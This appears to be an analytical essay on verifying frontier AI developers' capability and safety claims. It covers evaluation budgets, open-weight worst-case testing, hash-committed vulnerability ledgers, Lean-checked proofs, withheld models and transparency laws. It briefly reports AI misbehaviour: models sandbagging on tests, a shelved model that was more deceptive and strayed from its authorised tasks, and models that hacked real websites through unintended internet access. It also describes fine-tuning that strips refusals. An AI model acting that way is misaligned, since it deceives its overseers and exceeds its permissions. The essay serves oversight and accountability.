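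The effect of computing time is the best documented. In AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. AISI also estimates time horizons, using a success rate of 80% rather than METR's 50%. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones a regulator most wants to know about. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so a limit that was generous a year ago may now considerably understate what models can do.

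AISI recommends plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, the tester has somewhat better grounds for saying that the model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. None did on AISI's two ranges, where *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that scores rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor. A plateau can also be misleading. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that a time limit or a cap on the number of moves can produce one.

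That study also varied how the models could use their budget, letting them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other they learned only that the tester had saved the answer. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark, while the benefit of feedback varied. A hacker can often see whether an exploit worked, so a test that allows one answer and gives no feedback may understate what a hacker could do with the model.

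Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. Under ExploitBench's standard harness, Mythos Preview was the only model in Cheng and colleagues' comparison to reach arbitrary code execution on any task. One other model on the public scoreboard did so on 2 of the 41 tasks, but only with a proprietary harness. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with some resources removed. According to The Decoder's report on the May retest, the model's performance fell more when it lost access to the running system than when it lost the source code, even when the flaw lay purely in the code. A test that provided only the source code would have underestimated the model.

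Good elicitation also requires both the model and its developer to try. Either may underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and no existing method detects this reliably enough for a tester to rule it out. Sandbagging can't fake a success, so it weakens only claims that a model cannot do something and comparisons in which one model seems to fall short.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

The problem is hardest when developers publish a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Testing the released model therefore reveals little about what modified versions could do.

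Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train one of them to reach the capability level it calls High. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

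They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less able. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High capability level, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3. The hacking scores hardly changed. On five simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other training and sampling methods, none of which added more than four percentage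 points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. This is a much better "cannot" claim than most because OpenAI specifies the attacker, the attacker's resources and the threshold the model stays below. Few attackers in 2025 could have trained the model more skilfully than OpenAI. Outsiders also have the weights and can try to refute the claim, although OpenAI kept its dangerous versions private and only outlined its methods.

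Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no examples of real unknown flaws, and that their tools were basic. They also acknowledge that they did not put back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which a determined attacker might do. They warn that a series of open models, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

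The comparison with o3 is also only as reliable as the judgement that o3 was below High, which was itself a "cannot" claim. A test on which every model scores zero can't show how close any of them is to succeeding. And the claim has to hold for as long as people keep copies of the weights, even against training methods and tools that did not exist in 2025.

### Moonshot's trimmed model

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with a lot of additional training. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, as it had for K3, and said it had first reduced the model's hacking ability. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

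*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to limit the model's ability to exploit software flaws. The company noticed this ability improving during training and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises at a later stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The version trained with the security material and exercises solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without them, solved 81%.

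Developers rarely publish a comparison like this, and it is more informative than a single score. Both versions were given the same tasks under the same conditions, so a poor harness would probably have lowered both scores. But the test may have been very small. Constantin also gives scores of 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, and all four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks (19, 17, 7 and 18 solved) or a multiple of 21. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the data removed, a difference that chance could easily produce.

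Those two tasks would also decide whether Moonshot kept to its aim among open models. Its model is one task behind DeepSeek's at 81%, but would have been ahead at 90.5%. Moonshot also says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A model that solves 81% of such tasks can plainly write exploits, and Moonshot doesn't claim otherwise. It has little reason to exaggerate that figure when it is trying to look careful. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools earlier that month.

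Moonshot's test also measured the model as released, whereas OpenAI's measured what an attacker could turn its own model into. Someone with the weights, enough computing time and security data could try to restore what Moonshot removed, and the 90.5% version is a rough guide to what they might recover. Removing data may also have little effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, and the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut.

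OpenAI's attempt to train a better hacker barely raised the score, while Moonshot's additional training took K3 from 33.3% to 90.5% on the in-house test, even though Maier writes that nobody was deliberately training it to hack. The models, budgets and tests all differed, so Moonshot's result does not refute OpenAI's. But it suggests that modest specialised training can miss gains that extensive general training would bring, and an attacker may get those gains from another developer's work.

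Moonshot promised the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November. With the weights, outsiders can test the released model themselves, but they can't check the reduction without the version that scored 90.5%.

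## Evidence from a model's results and from costly decisions

A developer that keeps its model private can still let outsiders check the model's results. If a model finds a flaw in a web server, the server's maintainers can confirm the flaw without knowing anything about the model. This works only for claims about what a model can do, not what it cannot do. Dangerous results are also awkward to disclose, because a developer that publishes an unrepaired flaw as evidence reveals it to attackers.

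### Committing to a secret

A hash commitment avoids that risk. It lets a developer prove later that it already had a document on a certain date, without showing the document at the time. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The developer picks a long random number *r* and publishes

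*c* = H(document, *r*).

When it is safe, the developer publishes the document and *r*. Anyone can then recompute the code and check whether it matches *c*.

The code hides the document because nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code. An outsider can only guess the document, hash each guess and compare the result with the code. This would be easy if the document were short and predictable. If a developer committed to only a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, an outsider could find the score in at most 101 guesses. The random number prevents this because the outsider would have to guess it too.

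The code also commits the author to the document. To swap it for another, the author would have to find two documents with the same code. Such pairs exist, because there are more possible documents than codes, but finding one takes too much computation to be practical. With SHA3-224, a standard function that produces 224-bit codes, it would take about 2^112 attempts.

Anthropic used this function in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so they could describe very few. For some of the others, they published hashes of documents, including ones describing attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to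 the software's maker.

According to a footnote, the committed files "could be empty", so the hash is not evidence of capability until the developer reveals the document. The flaw described in the document then becomes the evidence, and the date of the hash shows that the developer did not copy the flaw from someone who published it after that date.

Someone can also abuse commitments by committing to a thousand forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. This works less well with software flaws, because each one revealed has to be real, but a developer could still pad its list of commitments with worthless files to look productive. The remedy is a permanent public list of commitments, which lets outsiders see how many the developer never opens.

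### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic has kept such a list since May 2026, and on 2 November it held 7,349 commitments. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a description of the flaw, its location, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the code that triggers it. The fields do not include a random number, but nobody could plausibly guess a full technical report word for word. Anthropic marks the hashes it withdraws but never removes them.

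Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the whole programme:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| All reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
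| Patched | 629 |

The count of 629 patches is the most persuasive figure because the maintainers who wrote them don't work for Anthropic and had to be convinced that something was worth fixing. Anthropic also considers patches a more reliable measure than the firms' confirmations, though a slow one.

The 94.2% comes from the six firms, which Anthropic hired, and it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real ones that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The firms have reviewed about one candidate in six, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, so the same share of the other 31,590 may not hold up. About 63% of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through this review, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives.

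Severity ratings raise a similar problem. The firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 88% of 1,868 flaws, but of the 302 that Claude rated critical, they agreed on only 170, or 56%, and rated the rest lower. In April, when the firms had reviewed 198 reports, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical flaws if the agreement held. The overall agreement has held, but the agreement on critical flaws is much too low to simply extrapolate from Claude's own ratings.

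The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes suggest. In May Anthropic wrote that the ledger allowed a flaw's existence and commitment date to "be proved". According to the November page, the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A sceptic should therefore date each commitment from the first copy of the ledger saved by someone outside the company. For example, Coopersmith (2026) posted the first totals to a public mailing list on 23 May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so anyone can confirm that Anthropic was reporting 1,596 disclosed flaws by then. A saved copy of the hashes would likewise show that each commitment listed in it existed by the day the copy was made.

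Outsiders have already used the ledger to check Anthropic's work. About three weeks after it opened, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that Anthropic had revealed only 27 flaws and that ten others had passed its 90-day deadline for disclosure. In several cases the patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report, presumably because the maintainer had learned of the flaw from someone else, so Anthropic had found a real flaw that was already known. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but readers can check his observations against the ledger. Anthropic has since corrected the ledger too, lowering three totals between October and November because it found that many reported flaws were duplicates of its own.

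Disclosing a software flaw that a model found doesn't show how much human help the model had or how often it failed. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple method in which they gave the model a program and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. These details come from Anthropic, and a reader could not have worked them out from the flaw alone.

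The number of flaws is some evidence against heavy human involvement. A company could secretly pay experts to find ten impressive flaws and credit them to its model, but finding thousands in 680 projects within a year would take a large staff, and someone would probably reveal the secret.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is a simpler case, because a proof is usually safe to publish and a famous open problem is hard to dismiss as trivial. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in the programming language Lean, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians have tended to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, but Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that they can build on a formalised proof wherever it appeared. A government that distrusts OpenAI can likewise download a proof and run the checker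 itself.

OpenAI let anyone check the results of an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts the model had written on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would have rejected a proof with that error.

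Even with Lean, a person has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Xena illustrates this with a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that *a*^n + *b*^n never equals *c*^n for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement in the code is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove the false version. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove than Fermat's would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of the easier theorem.

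Of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, Xena found about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so the proof checker Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it had. Xena has no reason to think that the code for the remaining theorems states the wrong result, but for many of them nobody had yet compared the code with the paper. For some theorems, this comparison takes a lot of work. To confirm that a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups proves the right statement, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions.

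Running the checker can also be hard. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, Xena reports that an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and that the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. Borrowing a machine is fine between colleagues, but a suspicious government would want to use its own.

A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but a rival trying to gauge the model also wants to know how often it succeeds and how much help it had. OpenAI published more about this than developers usually do. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release also included figures on how many problems the model had attempted. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), it attempted about 4,000,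 and OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 published problems as fully solved. That is roughly 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted.

If a developer doesn't disclose the number of attempts, readers have to guess how often its model succeeds. After OpenAI announced ten results in August, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, passed on a rumour that OpenAI's team had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of about 2%. One solved problem is enough to prove that a model can solve a hard problem, but a model that solves 2% of them is a very different research tool from one that solves half.

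The human contribution is harder to establish. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues note that it published the prompts for only ten. Outsiders can't rerun even those because OpenAI has not released the model. Researchers objected to this secrecy, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). People can also improve results by choosing among a model's attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems in an earlier exercise, First Proof, it had presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people.

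Anthropic disclosed more about two attacks on encryption that Mythos Preview developed by the summer of 2026. It put the cost of each at about $100,000, quoted its researcher's prompts for one of them verbatim, and released the model's reasoning at the key step. The prompts contained no cryptography and mostly told the model, which had called the task impossible, to keep trying. Readers still have to trust that Anthropic quoted every prompt that mattered.

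The two attacks also differed in how easy they were to check. A checker can run the attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, from start to finish and see that it works. The other attack, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, needs far more data than anyone could collect, so a checker can't run it in full. The model took a week to find that attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

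An attack that is practical to run allows a stronger demonstration, because the sceptic can set the problem and the developer can't pick a favourable example. Mythos Preview also found a way to break a shortened version of another cipher, LEA, in under an hour on a desktop computer. A foreign government could choose a secret key, give the developer about a billion messages encrypted with it, and check whether the developer returned the right key. The government wouldn't learn the method or anything about the model. It also wouldn't know whether a model or a team of cryptographers had devised the attack.

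### Who found the Navier–Stokes proof

That uncertainty became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved the Millennium Prize problem in mathematics on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, and the company said his prompts could not have influenced its model.

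A reader commenting on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) makes the milder charge that OpenAI chose the problem because it had heard that humans were close to a solution. If so, the company supplied no mathematics but did tell the model where to look, which is valuable in research.

The proof is correct whichever version of events is true, so it can't show which one is. The difference matters to a rival because a model that devised the method alone might do the same in weapons research, while one that needed a hint from two experts would depend on having such experts available. A dated hash of Buckmaster's draft could show when he had the idea, but not whether the idea reached OpenAI. Settling that would require the company's logs and training data, which outsiders can't see.

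OpenAI had faced complaints about credit before. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quoted a company spokesperson who took responsibility "for the correctness of these results". OpenAI's critics also wanted it to follow the academic norms that bind human mathematicians.

### Holding a model back

Developers also support their claims by giving something up. Anthropic announced in April that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, and offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing. Many readers took this as a sign that the model was very capable, since a company would be unlikely to turn away customers without a good reason.

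Withholding a model, however, is not a credible signal of its strength. A costly signal has to cost more for a developer who is lying, and withholding costs less when the model is weak. Suppose a reputation for having a dangerously capable model is worth 5. Keeping the model off the market for a few months costs a developer 10 in lost sales if the model is strong, but only 2 if it is weak, because few people would have bought it. A developer with a weak model then gains 3 by withholding it, while one with a strong model loses 5.

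The better evidence for Mythos Preview's strength came from people who could use or test it, including AISI, and from the flaws recorded in the ledger. Anthropic's partners would soon have noticed a weak model. At first they had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the rules to let partners share these with regulators and the public, which made a false claim about the model riskier.

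Withholding a model makes more sense as a signal of caution. Suppose any developer that withholds loses sales worth 10, but a careful one values not having enabled an attack at 8. Its net loss is 2, while a careless developer's is the full 10. If a reputation for caution is worth 5, only the careful developer will withhold. But if the delay is short and the lost sales come to only 3, the careless developer will withhold too and gain the same reputation. The dispute over whether such restraint is sincere or a form of marketing is therefore largely about how much the developer loses in sales.

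Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's caution was sincere. Carlini and colleagues said from the start that the company wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so it had postponed some of the revenue rather than given it up. Meanwhile, it got enormous publicity for a model that few people could try. This doesn't mean the caution was insincere, since a company can fear an attack and also enjoy the attention, but the episode would look much the same if it were.

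OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company dropped a release planned for October because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Customers may be drawn to a model that sounds dangerously capable, but few want one that deceives them. The admission is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but little evidence of what the model could do. Shelving it probably cost OpenAI only a modest amount, because the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

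On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Delaying training costs more than delaying a launch if expensive chips stand idle, but Anthropic can use them for other work. Outsiders also cannot know when the training would otherwise have begun, so a company already running late could have made the same announcement without changing its plans.

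The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is a fair reason not to expect much extra safety from it. But a delay can be expensive for one company and still make little difference to the field, so the estimate doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic little. To judge it as a signal, outsiders would need to know what the six weeks cost the company, which Anthropic could show by publishing its original schedule and how it used its chips instead.

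## Developers' published reports and the laws that require them

Companies rarely publish their training schedules or records of how they used their chips, but the leading developers publish long reports on their models. These reports are the main public source on what frontier models can do. Developers first published them voluntarily. Since January 2026, California has required them from companies that release frontier models, and the largest companies have the heaviest duties.

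### What the reports contain

A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, covers abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. It concludes that the model's abilities do not exceed those of Anthropic's most capable model. A risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date, including those only its staff use, and makes a case for how much risk they pose overall. Anthropic published its first in February 2026.

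The developer's own staff write both documents, choose most of the tests and decide what to leave out. Anthropic's policy adds some checks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on Anthropic's models adding little to existing risk. An independent reviewer is compulsory only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. Anthropic says the trust has also been able to request an outside review since April 2026.

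A reader can check a score on a public benchmark by running the same tasks on the released model, as long as the card describes the set-up correctly. Six days after Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 card, it corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget", a change that would matter greatly to anyone repeating the test. Readers can check much less of the biology results, because developers keep many of the questions secret and often run the tests on versions without safeguards. They can hardly check statements about the company itself, such as who has access to a model and whether its filters are switched on.

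### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The report covers events up to 15 July and disclosed a model the public had not heard of and a long failure in the company's safeguards.

The model, called Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The test is presumably a rough measure, since Mythos Preview is older than Mythos 5 but scored higher. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident in its assessment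 than before, because its most concrete tests no longer show improvements.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure involving classifiers, the programs that block answers likely to help somebody build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without any process that could have caught a would-be attacker. Nobody noticed the failure because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

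Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen conversations from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A developer is unlikely to invent an eleven-month failure of its own filters, so readers can be confident that it happened. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements because those statements damaged the person who made them. Readers have less reason to trust the disclosure of Model 2, because a secret model stronger than anything the company sells is likely to impress investors and recruits. No outsider can try the model, and Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release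 tests on it.

An admission is stronger evidence that a developer is honest in general if the developer could easily have kept quiet. Suppose a candid developer admits a hidden failure 80% of the time and a secretive one 10% of the time. A reader who initially thought a developer equally likely to be candid or secretive should be 89% sure it is candid after it admits such a failure. If the failure was about to leak anyway, a secretive developer might admit it 70% of the time, and the reader should then be only 53% sure.

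The filter failure is closer to the first case, because it left no logs and Anthropic could probably have hidden it. Anthropic also admits in the report that contractors at a few vendors obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This admission is weaker evidence of candour, because Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, so somebody else already knew.

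A developer's admission of some problems does not show that the reassuring statements in the same report are true. Anthropic benefits from the finding that nobody misused the unfiltered models, and that finding depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Mowshowitz considered the report moderately good news, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The company redacted one incident completely, but it also published a critique by an instance of Mythos 5 that had access to internal messages and code. The instance judged the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but here its critique let readers know that the redaction had hidden something important.

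Even a candid developer can report only what it knows. In February, while the filters were off, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as "very low". It now rates the February risk as "low" and says the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. Mowshowitz gives a second example, in which an Anthropic test gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times. Three incidents involved hacking real websites, and the company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

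### The record of voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven American companies made commitments to the White House that included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations. Nine more joined over the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was a little over 50%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. On protecting weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the public had no evidence that the company had kept its promise, though the company could have protected its weights and said nothing about its security.

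At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. A framework sets out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would then do. Four more companies joined later. METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, and xAI's was still a draft.

System cards have also come late or not at all. In 2025 Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first let the public use the model, and xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. A safety report is most useful before people start using the model, which is also when a company under competitive pressure is most tempted to skip it.

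The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. That edition used stricter criteria and included different companies, which explains part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies earn points for disclosing information whether or not it is true, so the index is like a count of the states that filed returns under the Biological Weapons Convention.

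The closest international equivalent of those returns is the Hiroshima reporting framework, named after the G7 process that produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run it since February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The twenty organisations in the first round ranged from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to small technology firms, so the total is a poor guide to how many frontier developers take part. The answers describe a company's general procedures, so a rival government could learn very little from them about any one model.

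### What California requires

As in Dye's model, a developer that doesn't publish a voluntary report may be hiding a bad result, or it may have nothing to hide. A legal duty to report removes most excuses for silence, and the law can also penalize lying.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models above a set amount of computing, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, sets out these duties:

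- **Framework:** a large developer must publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must comply with what it publishes. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- **Report at release:** it must summarise its assessments of these risks, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough.
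- **Incident reports:** it must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- **Internal use:** it must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential.
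- **False statements:** it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

The public would not have learned about Model 2 from a release report. The law requires that report when a developer makes a model available to others, so a developer does not have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use. Officials might see a confidential summary, but investors, foreign governments and the public would not. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract, so a rival state will learn very little about American military AI from the disclosures it requires.

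The ban on false statements is most useful for claims about what a developer did, and it supports claims that a model can do something more than claims that it cannot. If a company writes that it ran a test it never ran, a prosecutor can prove the lie from the company's records. The statement "we found no evidence that the model can design a pathogen" is harder to attack, because it is true even if the test was weak. The prosecutor would have to show that the statement was misleading, and the developer could reply that it believed the test was adequate.

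Someone also has to discover when a developer has lied. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

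These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed the group. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The definition also appears to exclude contractors, such as those on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms. The size of the group matters because each extra person who knows of a lie makes exposure more likely. If 20 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 33%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report would be 64%.

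### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two other states have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March aligned it with California's law. The New York act lets the state's financial regulator write further rules, a power California's emergency office largely lacks. Illinois followed in July, over strong opposition from the Trump administration. Its law's main innovation, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is a yearly audit by an independent third party.

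The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. For the most capable models, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a model report, usually before release, that justifies the decision to release the model. The report must include random samples of inputs and outputs from the model's evaluations, so officials can judge whether the developer interpreted the results fairly. The Code also expects developers to put serious effort into elicitation and to guard against sandbagging. Most leading American developers signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

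| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Who gets the report on a new model** | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
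| **Yearly audit by outsiders** | No | No | Yes | No, but outside evaluators test some models |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the European system, developers tell officials more but publish less. Their confidential reports can include details too sensitive to publish, but a foreign government has to either trust the AI Office's judgement of those details or do without the information.

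Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals that would each let the government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

### Enforcement so far

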